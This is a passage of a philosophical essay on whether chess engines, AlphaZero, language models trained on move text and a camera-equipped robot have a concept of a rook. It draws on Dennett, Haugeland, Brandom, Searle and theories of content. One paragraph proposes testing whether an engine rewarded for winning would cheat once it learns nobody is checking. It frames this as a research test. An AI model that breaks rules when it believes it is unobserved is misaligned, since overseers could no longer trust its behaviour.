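| Content and target (Cummins) | The same, applied to the present game | Yes |

The robot's insides are the same under both sets of rules, so on the accounts where the answer is "yes", it is wrong only because a different federation's rules are in force. People can be wrong in the same way. A spectator who took the piece for a rook at a US Chess event would be wrong about the game, even though she had seen the piece's shape correctly.

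The two functional accounts may not conflict. The detector's state could be about towers, while the entry it causes in the robot's record of the board is about rooks. The detector would then have worked correctly in the US game, and the mistake would come from the step where the robot treats every tower as a rook. This seems the most natural description of what went wrong, and it suggests that the record is a better place than the camera to look for a concept of a rook.

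### Wood, software or role

AlphaZero trained entirely in software, so no wooden rook caused any of its states. Its rook states could be about wooden pieces, entries on its virtual board, or the rook's role in the game.

Of the things AlphaZero's rook concept might refer to, wooden pieces are the least likely. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people can think about enriched uranium without ever having been in contact with it, because other people have passed information on. A similar chain connects wooden rooks to AlphaZero through the people who programmed the rules. But people could have invented chess on a computer, without ever making a wooden set, and AlphaZero would have learned exactly the same things.

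The information account favours the virtual board, since the input grid for rooks matches that board's entries with probability 1. In a game played entirely in software, there is no other board for these entries to describe. They determine which moves are legal and who has won, so they are the pieces, just as a bottle top is a rook when it serves as one. AlphaZero has therefore dealt with rooks, and not only with representations of them.

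AlphaZero's states can't be about a role alone, because a role is not a thing on the board and can't cause anything. But the states were useful in training because of what the pieces could do, which doesn't depend on whether the pieces are made of wood or software. A state therefore seems best described as being about a piece with the rook's role on a particular square in the current game. If engineers connect AlphaZero to a camera and a wooden board, it can play well immediately, and this description lets us explain its success in the same way as before. If its states were only about software entries, they would be about the wrong things once it switched to the wooden board, and we couldn't explain why it still played well.

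This doesn't mean that AlphaZero can think about the role itself, for instance by asking whether an upturned rook should count as a queen, because representing things that have a role requires much less.

### Training as a history of selection

If AlphaZero's internal activations have functions, these must come from training, and so it matters whether training is enough like natural selection.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training is relevantly like natural selection, because it preserves internal states that help a network do its task. Goldstein and Levinstein agree. They note that mutations are random, whereas training adjusts a network's weights in the direction that reduces its errors, but they think this difference is irrelevant because both processes create a standard of success. Training is probably more like an animal's learning than like evolution, since it usually changes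 one network gradually rather than choosing among many. Theories of function already allow for this. Shea, for example, includes learning from feedback among the processes that can give a state its function, along with natural selection and contributing to a system's own survival.

In self-play, the feedback is the result of the game. States that kept track of the opponent's rooks helped AlphaZero win, and training strengthened them. A hand-written engine such as Shannon's also has a history, because programmers keep routines that work and discard those that don't. But 4 stands for a rook in Shannon's program partly because he meant it to, and that is not yet a physical explanation.

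The function that training gives a move-text model is harder to identify, because the model only learns to predict the next characters in game records. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this prediction its proximate function and argue that it can lead to further, "ultimate" ones. A network can memorise sequences of text or keep track of whatever produced them, which is often far more efficient. Suppose each player makes four moves that don't interfere with any of the others. Each player can make them in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 different records of the same position. A model that represented the position could learn what tends to happen next once for all 576 records, and training would favour such a model. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite research on a network trained on Othello games as evidence that this can happen.

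Williams is more cautious, because training on text corrects a model when its predictions differ from the text, whether or not the text is true. He imagines that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków but hardly anyone has heard. A model that still answers "Warsaw" would be wrong, but it would still be doing well by the standard of its training, because most people would write the same thing. Similarly, if FIDE abolished castling tomorrow, a model trained on move text would go on predicting it, in line with the game records it learned from but against the new rules.

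Some critics think training on text never gives a model functions that concern the world. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) argues that the states of a language model trained only on text represent which words occur together, and that later training directs them towards human beliefs. Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (2026), argues that such models borrow their connection with the world from the people who rate their answers. These objections have much less force against AlphaZero, which learned from neither text nor human ratings. A routine that applied the rules of chess determined whether it had won.

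Functions of this kind may also be too easy to acquire. In a comment on a post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, Wojciech Kryszak points out that people also adjust simple controllers, such as those that keep a machine's temperature steady, until their internal states guide them successfully, and asks what the difference is. A defender could accept that these controllers have very simple representations. This would be a problem if representing something were enough to have a concept of it, but a controller's state for "too hot" has almost none of the uses that philosophers require of a concept.

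### An accidental copy of a trained engine

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, producing an exact copy of a person. The copy, known as Swampman, has no past. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a similar case in which someone fills an untrained language model with random numbers that, by an extraordinary coincidence, exactly match those in a trained one. They conclude that the model's states represent nothing. Training didn't select those states for anything, so there is no fact about which outputs are successes and which are failures.

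If the same thing happened with AlphaZero, the accidental copy would play just as well. It would respond to an undefended rook with the same internal changes and make the same capture. Yet on this view only the original would have represented the rook. By contrast, an ordinary copy, such as a download of Leela Chess Zero's weights, has those weights because they worked well in training, so it shares the original's history.

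As Landau and Keren explain, Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled content at first, but thinks Swampman could acquire it by interacting with the world and learning from the results. A chess engine whose weights no longer change can't learn in this way, even over thousands of games. It might still acquire functions if its owners kept it running because it won, since its states would then contribute to its survival.

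According to other theories, the accidental copy has representations as soon as it exists. Fodor's dependence concerns what would cause what, not what has happened in the past, and Cummins's structural match needs no history either. Functionalists who define the rook state by its present role would agree.

To show that checkmate is a success for the copy, we need some fact about what it is aiming at. The rules of chess define checkmate whatever the machine's past, but they don't settle this, because they apply equally to a game in which both players are trying to lose. The copy's search and scoring already steer it towards checkmate, and for someone who accepts that as an aim, the missing history will not matter much. I would not rest the case against a machine's having a concept on the copy's accidental origin alone.

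### From text to the board

Williams mainly asks whether a language model that deals only with text can exploit a match with the real world. He concludes that nothing rules it out in principle, but the evidence so far is only suggestive. One reason for caution is that text itself has a structure that matches the world. If a model's states for colour words are arranged like the colours, this may only be because people use the words for similar colours in similar ways.

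He proposes an experiment to distinguish the two possibilities. Researchers would alter a model's internal states to match the real-world structure more closely, then alter them to match the patterns in the text more closely, and see which change improved its performance more. They would measure performance by the quality of the model's predictions if it was trained only on text, or by the accuracy of its answers if people had also trained it to answer accurately.

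Chen and colleagues (2023) came close to this when they altered two models' internal states for cities. When a change moved a city away from its real location, the models became worse at naming its country. Williams notes that the researchers measured whether the answers were true, although both models had learned only to predict text. The researchers also didn't compare this effect with the effect of changing how well the internal states matched patterns in the text.

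Chess is a good subject for the full experiment because the records and the board differ in known ways. When White castles kingside, the record shows only "O-O", but the rook has moved to f1. A model that tracked only where the letter R had appeared would miss this, whereas a model that tracked the board could predict a later rook move from f1 to e1.

Chess records are more closely tied to their subject than ordinary text is. As Williams observes, people often talk about things that are absent, imaginary or long gone, so the word "coconut" is weak evidence that there is a coconut nearby. A complete and accurate record of a game from the usual starting position determines where every piece stands, which meets even Dretske's demand for a probability of 1. Evidence that a move-text model represents rooks would therefore not show that language models represent coconuts.

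### When two networks match

Machine-learning researchers commonly call any useful internal encoding a representation. Landau and Keren accept this as engineering language but object to stronger claims, especially the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Huh's team compared networks by checking whether inputs that one network encoded similarly were also encoded similarly by another. They found that larger and more capable networks tended to match more closely, and suggested that the networks were all converging on the structure of a single underlying reality.

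Part of the match may be accidental. As Landau and Keren report, Gröger and colleagues (2026) showed that chance correlations are more likely in bigger networks. When they corrected for this, many of the matches disappeared, but some local ones remained.

Even a perfect match would not show what either network represents. Fodor's comparison of chess with a war applies to networks too. If one of two identical networks had learned to win at chess and the other to predict the movements of real tanks, a mistake in the first would lose a game, while a mistake in the second would be a false prediction. Landau and Keren argue that to find out what a network's states represent, researchers need to identify the parts of the network that carry content, trace their effects on the rest of it, and explain how they contribute to success or failure at a task.

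## Interpretation from outside and commitment to the rules

Most theories of content ask what makes a state inside the machine about rooks. Daniel Dennett started from the outside, holding that a chess computer has beliefs about rooks if people can predict its moves well by treating it as having them. The philosopher John Haugeland thought this left out commitment to the rules, which he considered essential. Players who take a piece to be a rook won't accept an illegal move as a rook move.

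### Three ways to predict one move

Suppose a computer is playing White. Its rook is on d1, Black has just left a queen undefended on d8, and the squares between them are empty. In "Intentional Systems", the first essay in *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett describes three ways an opponent could predict the computer's move.

From the physical stance, she would start with the electrical state of the machine and use the laws of nature to trace the effects of her last keystroke until a move appeared on the screen. Dennett thinks this would work in principle but take an absurd amount of labour. From the design stance, she would follow the program's instructions, listing the rook's moves, examining the replies, scoring the results and picking the best. This works only if every part works as designed. If the processor is overheating, she needs the physical stance to predict what will go wrong.

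From the intentional stance, she would ignore the circuits and the code. She would reason that the computer wants to win, knows that a rook can go from d1 to d8, and has noticed that the queen is undefended, so it will take the queen. This takes only a moment's thought, but it is the riskiest method because it assumes that the computer will do something sensible, and a weak program might miss the capture.

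Dennett asks for less than Lewis's functionalism does. He sees no reason to think that two people who believe that snow is white are running the same program in any useful sense. He proposes that they are alike in that we can attribute this belief to both of them and make good predictions from it. He admits that this looks circular, but answers that two very different devices can be in the same state of a Turing machine, an abstract model of a computer, simply because one predictive scheme describes them both that way. He therefore wants rules for attributing beliefs, and thinks it was a mistake to look for a physical definition of belief.

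### The queen that comes out early

The early-queen example that Block disputes comes from Dennett's review, also in *Brainstorms*, of Fodor's *The Language of Thought*. The designer of a chess program had complained that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. This was useful to know because an opponent could usually expect to chase the queen around the board. But the habit was only the combined effect of routines that each did something else.

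Dennett concludes that a machine can have a belief without storing it as a separate item. Extending this to concepts takes another step, since the program presumably did have a symbol for the queen. On Dennett's approach, having the concept of a rook would mean being predictable from a whole range of attributed beliefs about rooks, such as that this one can reach d8 or that it is worth more than a bishop. A network could then have the concept even if researchers found no part of it that corresponded to rooks alone.

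Block objected that no such belief causes the program's moves. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) rejects the idea of causation behind objections like this. He imagines a restaurant window sign offering a free lunch. The sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and what people take it to mean predicts the size of the crowd better than its colour or lettering does. Dennett holds that finding a predictive pattern of this kind is finding a causal power. He also compares some rules of thought to the principles of aerodynamics, which a bird's wings conform to without containing any statement of them.

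This defends the attribution as a useful causal explanation, but the difference Block found remains. A human player with the same habit, unlike the program, can notice it and stop.

### Does the concept depend on the observer?

In "Intentional Systems", Dennett says that something is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. A textbook section called *The Intentional Stance* takes him to mean that a chess machine's beliefs are just a product of the stance we adopt towards it, and that the stance is justified by its usefulness. If so, an engine might have the concept of a rook only while someone was playing against it.

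*Real Patterns* is largely a reply to worries of this kind. Dennett asks us to imagine a picture made of 900 dots, each black or white. Listing the dots one by one takes 900 bits. If the picture consists of ten rows, each alternating between ten black dots and ten white ones, saying so takes far fewer bits, and may still take fewer if we have to add a list of exceptions. According to Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

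The same test applies to chess moves. Suppose White has 30 legal moves and, as far as we know, each is equally likely. Recording which one White plays takes log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. Dennett estimates that the intentional stance can usually rule out only about 90% of the legal moves. That leaves three, and recording one of three takes about 1.6 bits. Over 40 such moves this saves about 133 bits, minus the bits needed to record any moves it wrongly ruled out. We also have to state the rules and aims of chess, but only once for any number of games. This shorter description is possible whether or not anyone is observing the game.

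Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. Each cell on a grid is on or off, and has eight neighbours. A cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next step, a cell with exactly two on stays as it is, and any other cell will be off. Some arrangements of cells travel across the grid or destroy others, and together they can form a general-purpose computer, which could run a chess program. The writer William Poundstone calculated that a self-reproducing pattern containing such a computer would need about 10^13 cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would be about three kilometres across.

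Anyone could in principle predict this machine perfectly by applying Conway's rule to every cell. Someone who guessed that it was playing chess could predict it nearly as well by working out White's best move. The grid has no hidden workings, so if the machine has beliefs about rooks, they can only be patterns in the cells, which Dennett thinks is enough to make them real.

This meets the worry about the opponent who goes home, but the interpretation still depends partly on observers. The chess prediction works only after someone has decided which groups of cells count as which symbols. For the program that could be playing either noughts and crosses or the number game, both descriptions compress its behaviour equally well. Dennett accepts an even stronger indeterminacy. Two people may attribute different beliefs to the same person and make different predictions, yet both predict well overall,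 because each treats as noise what the other treats as pattern. He thinks there may be no further fact about which of them is right.

The endgame tablebase is a harder case for Dennett. "It wants to give checkmate and knows what its rook can do" predicts the table's moves extremely well, so the table seems to pass his test. He could accept this and say that the table has the concept only in a minimal way. In *Back from the Drawing Board* (1993), he says that we call a thermostat an intentional system for the same reason we call zero a number, because excluding it would leave us with a worse boundary. He could also point out that if we add a pawn, the table has no entry for the new position, so the prediction that it will find a sensible move fails, while an ordinary engine carries on playing. Differences in internal organisation tend to affect behaviour once there are too many situations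 to list. But organisation then matters only through its effect on behaviour, whereas for Block a lookup table would lack intelligence even if its list were long enough.

### Deep Blue and Kasparov

Dennett also thinks that people exaggerate the internal differences between chess computers and human players. In *MIT Technology Review* (2007), he argues that Deep Blue and Kasparov both searched through possible continuations and avoided wasting time on unpromising ones, although commentators had said that the computer won by brute force and Kasparov relied on insight. Kasparov could recognise that large parts of the search weren't worth examining, so his search would have had a very different shape, but Dennett doesn't regard this as an entirely different way of choosing a move.

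Deep Blue's designers had done much of its analysis in advance, and Kasparov had likewise benefited from generations of players, coaches and books. Dennett argues that saying Kasparov used intuition only means that he couldn't explain how the good moves came to him. His brain must also have built its skill out of parts that understood nothing about chess, namely individual neurons.

This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks that mindless parts rule out a concept of a rook, but it is weaker as evidence that the two players worked alike. Dennett himself says that nobody knows how Kasparov's brain played chess, which counts against confident claims of similarity as well as difference.

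Dennett does accept one difference between computers and people. A human player may offer a draw or resign because she is bored, embarrassed or hungry. Programmers can add a rule for accepting draws, but the machine he describes has no life outside chess to give it such reasons. In *Back from the Drawing Board* he lists other things that chess computers couldn't do, including cheating, knocking over the table and losing on purpose to cheer up a friend. He grants that this leaves their intentionality "seriously attenuated" but doubts that it matters much to his theory, though Haugeland thought it mattered a great deal.

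### Haugeland's argument

Haugeland's argument begins from the idea that some rules create the activity they govern. Lorini and Żełaniec's *Introduction* quotes the Polish legal theorist Znamierowski, who wrote in 1924 that there would be no moves of the rook without the rules of chess. Placani gives the example of castling. Anyone can slide a king and a rook along a board in the right way, but this counts as castling only in a game of chess.

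Haugeland set out his argument in "Truth and Rule-Following", an essay in his book *Having Thought* (1998). *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, a critical discussion of the book, quotes its main claims. Applied to the rook, they can be reconstructed like this:

1. To think about an object, you must be able to get it wrong. It must even be possible for everyone to get it wrong together.
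2. The ability to recognise and move pieces doesn't by itself make any mistake possible. You see a rook on d1 and, one move later, see it on e2. Taken alone, the two observations don't conflict.
3. Agreement with other people can't be what makes you right. A proper greeting is whatever everyone treats as one, so everyone can't be wrong about it.
4. Observations can conflict if there are standards that rule out most combinations of them. A rook can't go from d1 to e2 in one move, so either you misread the board or something illegal has happened.
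5. The standards can do this only for someone who can tell when they have been broken and won't let the violation stand. She must find out what went wrong and fix it or, if she can't, give up the game.
6. So only someone committed to the standards in this way can take a piece to be a rook.

Haugeland calls the abilities in step 2 mundane skills and the ability to detect violations a constitutive skill. A player needs both, because the standards have to exclude things that she would recognise if they happened. She can picture a rook going from d1 to e2, and she would notice if one did, but chess doesn't allow it. Haugeland accepts the odd consequence that, strictly speaking, there are no illegal chess moves, because someone who pushes a rook diagonally hasn't made a rook move.

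The argument offers an answer to the disjunction problem faced by causal theories. Haugeland holds that studying the robot's detector, however closely, cannot show that it is about rooks alone. We also need other observations, and standards by which they can count against a faulty observation.

*Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* objects that Haugeland makes these standards impossible to get wrong. According to him, changing them changes the game. If every cat turned out to be a robot, his account seems to imply that there had never been any cats, but most of us would probably say we had been wrong about what cats were. The discussion allows that his view may suit chess better, because people made up the rules. Even in chess, though, it doesn't suit a beginner who thinks rooks move diagonally. When someone corrects her, she learns the rules of the game she was already trying to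 play rather than switching to a new one.

Step 5 also seems too strong. A player who moves her rook to a better square while her opponent is out of the room lets the violation stand and hopes that he will too. Yet she plainly has the concept of a rook, since she couldn't have planned the fraud without it. Haugeland's defenders could reply that she still treats the move as a violation, which is why she hides it, and that she would object if her opponent did the same. That seems right, but it makes the required commitment weaker than a refusal to accept any illegal move.

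For Haugeland (2013), the ability to misuse something also depends on standards of this kind. Discussing the philosopher Martin Heidegger, he says that an ape could not *misuse* a stick, whatever it did with it. A person can misuse a screwdriver by scratching graffiti with it, however well that works, because screwdrivers are for driving screws. Being a screwdriver, like being a chess king, means having a role partly defined by other roles. On this view, an ape could push a rook around a board with great success without making a right or wrong move.

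### Answering for what you say

Robert Brandom, another American philosopher, connects concepts with the commitments people make to one another. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he argues that a parrot could learn to squawk "That's red" whenever it saw something red without having the concept of red. A person who calls something red commits herself to the claim that it is coloured and gives up the right to say that it is green. Others may ask for her reasons, and they keep track of what she is committed and entitled to say.

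If you say that the piece on d1 is a rook, you are committed to its being able to reach d8 when the squares between are empty. If you then say that it is protecting a pawn on e2, your opponent can point out that you have contradicted yourself. A conventional engine that prints "Rd8" takes on no such commitment. It gives no reasons and can't withdraw a claim when someone challenges it.

Brandom and Dennett both give other people an important part in determining what someone thinks. For Dennett, other people predict what the thinker will do and may be at fault if the prediction fails, whereas for Brandom they hold the thinker to commitments, and the thinker is at fault for not honouring them. At present, if a chess program makes an illegal move, people blame its programmers. Brandom's view leaves open whether we could ever reasonably hold the program itself responsible. On his view, a physical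 account of concepts would also have to explain in physical terms what holding someone responsible involves.

### Rules or laws?

In 2006 someone wrote to the website AskPhilosophers and suggested that computer chess has no rules, only things that happen and things that don't, much as with the laws of nature. George (2006) replied that human brains and bodies also obey the laws of nature, and that people had programmed the computer to behave as if it were following rules. He wondered whether the real worry was about consciousness, and asked whether human players are conscious of following rules or just act.

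George is right that something can obey laws of nature and also follow rules. But his answer doesn't show that the computer follows rules, because the programmers' intention could make it only a good imitation of a rule-follower. *Constitutive Rules and Agency* argues that the player's own intention determines whether it is following the rules. The rules of chess define a pattern of activity, and people follow the rules when they produce that pattern intentionally. Two children who happen to make only legal moves produce it without intending to. Whether a computer follows the rules then depends on whether it has intentions. Dennett would say it does if we can predict its moves by attributing intentions to it, while Haugeland would ask whether anything counts as a mistake for the computer itself.

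### An illegal input, a bug and a careless player

Suppose an engine has its rook on a1, and someone types an instruction to move it to b2. The program compares the instruction with its list of legal moves, finds no match and displays "illegal move". Dennett would readily say that the engine knows rooks don't move diagonally, because attributing this knowledge to it lets us predict what it will do in millions of positions.

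Haugeland's conditions give a more mixed result. The engine can represent a rook on b2, and it rejects the move that would put it there, so it can recognise a possibility that its standards exclude. But it never checks whether its own record is wrong. If someone has moved the real rook from a1 to b1 without the sensors detecting it, b1 to b2 is a legal move, but the engine will reject it every time.

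Suppose a programming error makes an engine fail to record that a rook has moved, so that three times in 1,000 games it castles after losing the right to. As with the stuck memory cell, we could call these mistakes or say that the engine plays a slightly different game perfectly. Dennett can accept both descriptions as real patterns. In *Real Patterns* he mentions a similar case, in which two people agree about everything a machine will do but disagree about which of its actions are errors. He thinks the question of who is right has no answer.

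The design stance doesn't settle the question either, because the programmers' plan forbids the illegal castling but their code permits it. For Haugeland, it matters that only the programmers would object to the move. The engine doesn't reject its own illegal castling, and if the same faulty code checks the opponent's moves, it won't reject illegal castling by the opponent.

A careless human player may also castle illegally because she has forgotten that her rook moved. She may do it more often than the engine, and may try to slide a rook through one of her own pawns. But when her opponent objects, she checks the record of the game, apologises and takes the move back. Haugeland can say that her mistakes don't count against her having the concept because she treats them as mistakes. Dennett can explain this too, because we can predict both the mistakes and the apologies if we attribute knowledge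 of the rules and poor attention to her. The engine with the bug never apologises or takes a move back, so we have less to predict by making the same attribution to it.

### A robot that checks its own mistakes

An engineer could probably build a machine that responds to a mistake as the careless player does. Suppose the chess robot with the camera is playing Black, and White moves a bishop from c1 to b2. The light is poor, and the detector reports a rook on b2. The robot's record already includes white rooks on a1 and h1, and the camera still detects them there. No legal move could have replaced the bishop on c1 with a third rook on b2.

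The robot could respond in four steps:

1. Compare the camera's report with every position that White could have reached in one legal move.
2. If none matches, find the legal positions that differ from the report on the fewest squares.
3. Turn up the light and look at those squares again.
4. Correct the record if the new report matches a legal position. Otherwise, stop the game and call for help.

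The second look shows a bishop on b2, so the robot corrects its first report. We can describe every step in terms of light, circuits and stored patterns, without mental terms. The robot has also done what Haugeland asked for in steps 4 and 5 of his argument. It used the rules of chess to find an error in what it had seen, and it didn't continue until it had fixed the error.

The robot has to keep to the rules while it does this. If it dropped a rule whenever an observation conflicted with the rule, it would never discover that an observation was mistaken. Haugeland calls the relevant skills resilient. *Rule-governed Practices in the Natural World*, which draws on his work, also treats resilience as important to genuine rule-following, and rule-following as part of human nature. It seems that engineers could readily build this kind of resilience into a robot.

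But a person can also question her understanding of the rules. Suppose White has promoted a pawn on d8 with an upturned rook under US Chess rules, and then moves that piece diagonally to capture a knight on g5. The robot will check the camera, find nothing wrong and stop the game. A human player might remember that an upturned rook counts as a queen in this federation. Haugeland thought it was an achievement in itself to find out whether there is a playable game at all, and what its standards are. A programmer could give the robot both federations' rules and have it try the second set when the first fails. That would deal with this case, but the robot would still be choosing from a list somebody else had written.

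Haugeland would probably say that the robot also lacks a stake in the game. He wrote elsewhere that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". The robot stops when its checks fail because it is programmed to stop. A programmer could change the code to make it continue, and nothing in the robot would resist. A committed player, by contrast, may keep to the rules even when she could win by breaking them and nobody would notice.

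In *Back from the Drawing Board*, Dennett replies that social norms, and people's commitment to them, must have developed from something simpler. Before people could hold one another to rules, creatures had to avoid errors without knowing it. The robot might be at that earlier stage. His account makes it plausible that commitment comes in degrees, but leaves open how much of it the concept of a rook requires.

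We could test an engine for some of what Haugeland would find missing. An engine that considers only legal moves can't be tempted to cheat, but designers could build one that also considers illegal moves, reward it for winning, and see whether it still keeps to the rules after it learns that nobody is checking. If it did, and went on doing so when cheating would bring a larger reward, it would have a disposition much like a committed player's, and we could describe that disposition in physical terms. But if giving a damn means that losing has to feel bad, we can't establish that the engine gives a damn by testing whether it cheats.

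## Whether having a concept requires conscious experience

An engineer could give a chess robot almost everything the accounts so far require. Its record of the board could guide its moves, training could have shaped that record because it was useful, and the robot could catch its own mistakes by checking against the rules. Some philosophers would still deny that it had the concept of a rook, because nothing in it is aware of rooks or understands anything about them.

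This kind of doubt is much older than computers. Gottfried Leibniz, who died in 1716, asked his readers to imagine a machine that seemed to think and feel, enlarged until they could walk around inside it like a mill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* recounts that he thought they would find only parts pushing on one another, and nothing to explain a perception. If Leibniz was right, no physical account of concepts can succeed, even for people. John Searle's more recent argument is narrower. He thinks brains are machines whose physical workings produce understanding, and he denies only that a machine could understand chess just by running the right program.

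### The chess room

In 1948 Alan Turing described a "paper machine" for chess, a program written in ordinary English for a person to carry out by hand. The operator wouldn't need to know how to play, or even that the instructions were about chess. A move such as "N-QB7", in the notation of the time, could be a meaningless string to him.

Searle used a similar set-up for Chinese in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). He turned to chess in 1999, when he reviewed a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil for The New York Review of Books. Kurzweil had suggested that Deep Blue was really thinking when it beat Kasparov. Searle imagines a man who can't play chess, locked in a room with a rule book. People pass him symbols that, unknown to him, describe chess positions. He looks up what to do and passes back other symbols. If the book is good enough he will win, and the people outside will say that he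 understands chess. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. The man carries out the same program as a chess computer.
2. Doing so doesn't make him understand chess.
3. Simply as something that runs the program, a computer has nothing that the man lacks.
4. So no computer understands chess just by running a program.

Searle adds that Deep Blue wasn't even thinking about numbers, because it had no way of knowing that its symbols stood for numbers. They could equally have stood for baseball plays or dance steps. He thinks the same objection applies to neural networks, since a symbol-manipulating machine can carry out any computation that a network can. A person could in principle do all the multiplication and addition in AlphaZero's network by hand, and on Searle's view they would know no more about chess at the end.

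### Could the man work out the game?

Step 2 is easy to accept for Chinese. Searle's example is the word for "hamburger", and the man seems unlikely to learn that this symbol is about food by sorting symbols by shape. He has a much better chance of learning what a symbol for a rook means.

Suppose the rule book contains Shannon's program, translated into English. The man keeps a list of 64 numbers in places labelled 0 to 63. Whenever he finds a 4, he follows a routine that moves through the list by ones and by eights, with instructions on where to stop. If the 4 is in place 27 and the rest of the list is empty, he writes down 24, 25, 26, 28, 29, 30 and 31, and then 3, 11, 19, 35, 43, 51 and 59. After a few days he might write the places in eight rows of eight and see that a 4 moves in straight lines until something blocks it.

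He could then discover that two sides take turns and that landing on one of the other side's numbers removes it. By then he could think that no 4 can jump, or wonder whether a 4 is worth more than a 3. He wouldn't know the word "rook", or that people usually carve the piece as a tower, but a player doesn't need to know either. He also wouldn't be certain that it was a game, because a war with the same structure would produce the same symbols. Still, he would know far more about the rook than the man in the Chinese room could find out about hamburgers.

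Answering Kurzweil's reply in The New York Review of Books the following month, Searle explained that the man doesn't understand Chinese because he has no way to get from the symbols to what they mean, and that if the man can't do this, the whole computer can't either. The man in the chess room does have a way, or at least most of one, so Searle's explanation doesn't apply to him.

Searle could answer that the man would learn chess by *studying* the program, with the help of what he already knew about space and games, whereas step 2 concerns what he gets from running it. That seems right, because he could follow the routine for years without noticing the straight lines, and nothing in Shannon's program searches its own routines for patterns. So a person can carry out a chess program without coming to understand chess, even though he could work out what a 4 means by studying the program.

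### The man and the whole system

Many critics accept that the man understands nothing but deny that this matters. In a letter, Kurzweil compared the man to a computer's central processing unit. He argued that the understanding would be spread across the whole program and the notes the man made while following it, and pointed out that he himself understands English although none of his neurons do.

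Searle had already answered this "systems reply" in 1980. He imagined that the man memorises the rule book, does all the work in his head and leaves the room. The whole system is then inside the man, and Searle argued that he still doesn't understand Chinese.

Chess makes this answer less convincing. A blindfold chess player keeps a position in her head and works out where each piece could go. The man who has memorised Shannon's program does much the same without realising what he is doing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jack Copeland objects that something in the man's head might understand even if the man doesn't. Parts of our brains solve the equations that let us catch a cricket ball, though few of us could solve them on paper.

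David Cole goes further and argues that running the program might create a separate mind. The Chinese room's answers to questions about its height or its breakfast wouldn't be true of Searle or reflect his memories or opinions. The chess room gives less evidence of this kind, since it produces only chess moves. But its moves serve an aim, and the aim needn't be the man's. Suppose someone bets against the room and offers him, in English, half the winnings if it loses. He would like to lose but doesn't know which symbols would do it, so he follows the book and wins. If anything in the room is trying to win, it isn't him. Having an aim is much less than having a mind, though, so this supports only a modest version of Cole's view.

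Searle also warns that the systems reply would attribute understanding to far too many systems. Under some description a stomach processes information, and nobody thinks it understands anything. But a defender of the reply doesn't have to attribute understanding to every system that processes information. A stomach has nothing like the engine's record, in which the same symbol can combine with any square and guide a search through possible moves.

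Another reply puts the computer in a robot, so that it can see and handle the things its symbols stand for. Searle responds by putting the man in the robot. Some of his symbols now come from a camera and others move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know this and only has more symbols to work with. Fodor objects that a man in a robot's head is the wrong kind of connection between symbols and the world, and that its failure doesn't show that every connection would fail.

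The ignorance of the man inside Searle's robot matters only if somebody inside the machine has to understand a state before it can be about anything. On causal and historical theories of content, nobody has to. The robot's state can be about rooks because of what causes it or what it is for, whether or not anything in the robot knows this. Dennett thinks Searle conflates two claims: that symbol manipulation can't produce meaning, and that it can't produce *consciousness* of meaning. The thought experiment supports the second claim much better than the first.

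### Original and derived intentionality

"Rd8" on a score sheet is about a rook only because people read it that way. Philosophers call this derived intentionality. A player's thought that her rook should go to d8 seems to be about the rook without anyone interpreting it, which would be original intentionality. For Searle, a chess computer is like the score sheet. In his 1980 paper, he argued that a computer's symbols seem to be about things only because programmers and users take them that way. Porter similarly appealed to an interpreting mind in the argument about Deep Blue.

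But people can be wrong about what a representation is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a photograph of Turing, which is still of Turing when someone mistakes him for another man. If it is a photograph of Turing because of how it was made, the robot's record might be about a rook for a similar reason, and spectators who took it to be about a bishop would be mistaken.

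Dennett denies that anything has original intentionality in Searle's sense. He thinks we attribute thoughts to grandmasters and machines for the same reason, which is that it helps us predict what they will do. This seems to threaten a regress, because attributing a thought is itself a thought, and its content would have to come from somewhere too. Dennett answers in "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987) that human purposes derive from natural selection, which has no thoughts.

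Schweizer, in *Conceptual Inversion and the Symbol Grounding Problem*, also rejects original intentionality, but he accepts much of Searle's argument. He agrees that computation can't settle what a symbol is about, because every formal system has many interpretations. He then argues that conscious experience can't settle it either. Searle's awareness of understanding English gives him a strong impression that his thoughts are directed at things in some special way, but according to Schweizer, this impression doesn't show that they are. A beginner who thinks rooks move diagonally may feel as sure as a grandmaster that she understands rooks.

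### Must content be able to become conscious?

Searle ties original intentionality to consciousness. In *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science* (1990), he argues for what he calls the Connection Principle, that an unconscious state has content of its own only if it could in principle become conscious. A sleeping player's belief that rooks can't jump meets this condition because she could wake up and consciously think it. If an engine has no capacity for consciousness, its 4 can never become a conscious thought, so on this principle it is about rooks only because its users interpret it that way.

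Searle rests the principle on what he calls aspectual shape, the way a thought presents its object under some aspects and not others. A player can think of a piece as a rook, and also as the thing her opponent has just touched, without realising that they are the same piece. This is close to the "as such" in the definition of a concept. But Shannon's program also responds to a 4 as something that moves in straight lines and not as something made of wood. Searle needs to explain why this selectivity isn't enough.

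In *What Is The Connection Principle?*, Fodor and Lepore couldn't find a version of the principle that was both plausible and in conflict with ordinary cognitive science. The version they examine most closely requires that each unconscious state could itself have been conscious. They give the example of a word on the tip of your tongue. While the word is unconscious, it influences your guesses, which often have the right first letter. Once it becomes conscious, you stop guessing and say it. If what a state does helps make it the state it is, the conscious state may be a different one with the same content. They compare a shout with a whisper. Both can have the content that the British are coming, but a particular shout probably couldn't have been a whisper.

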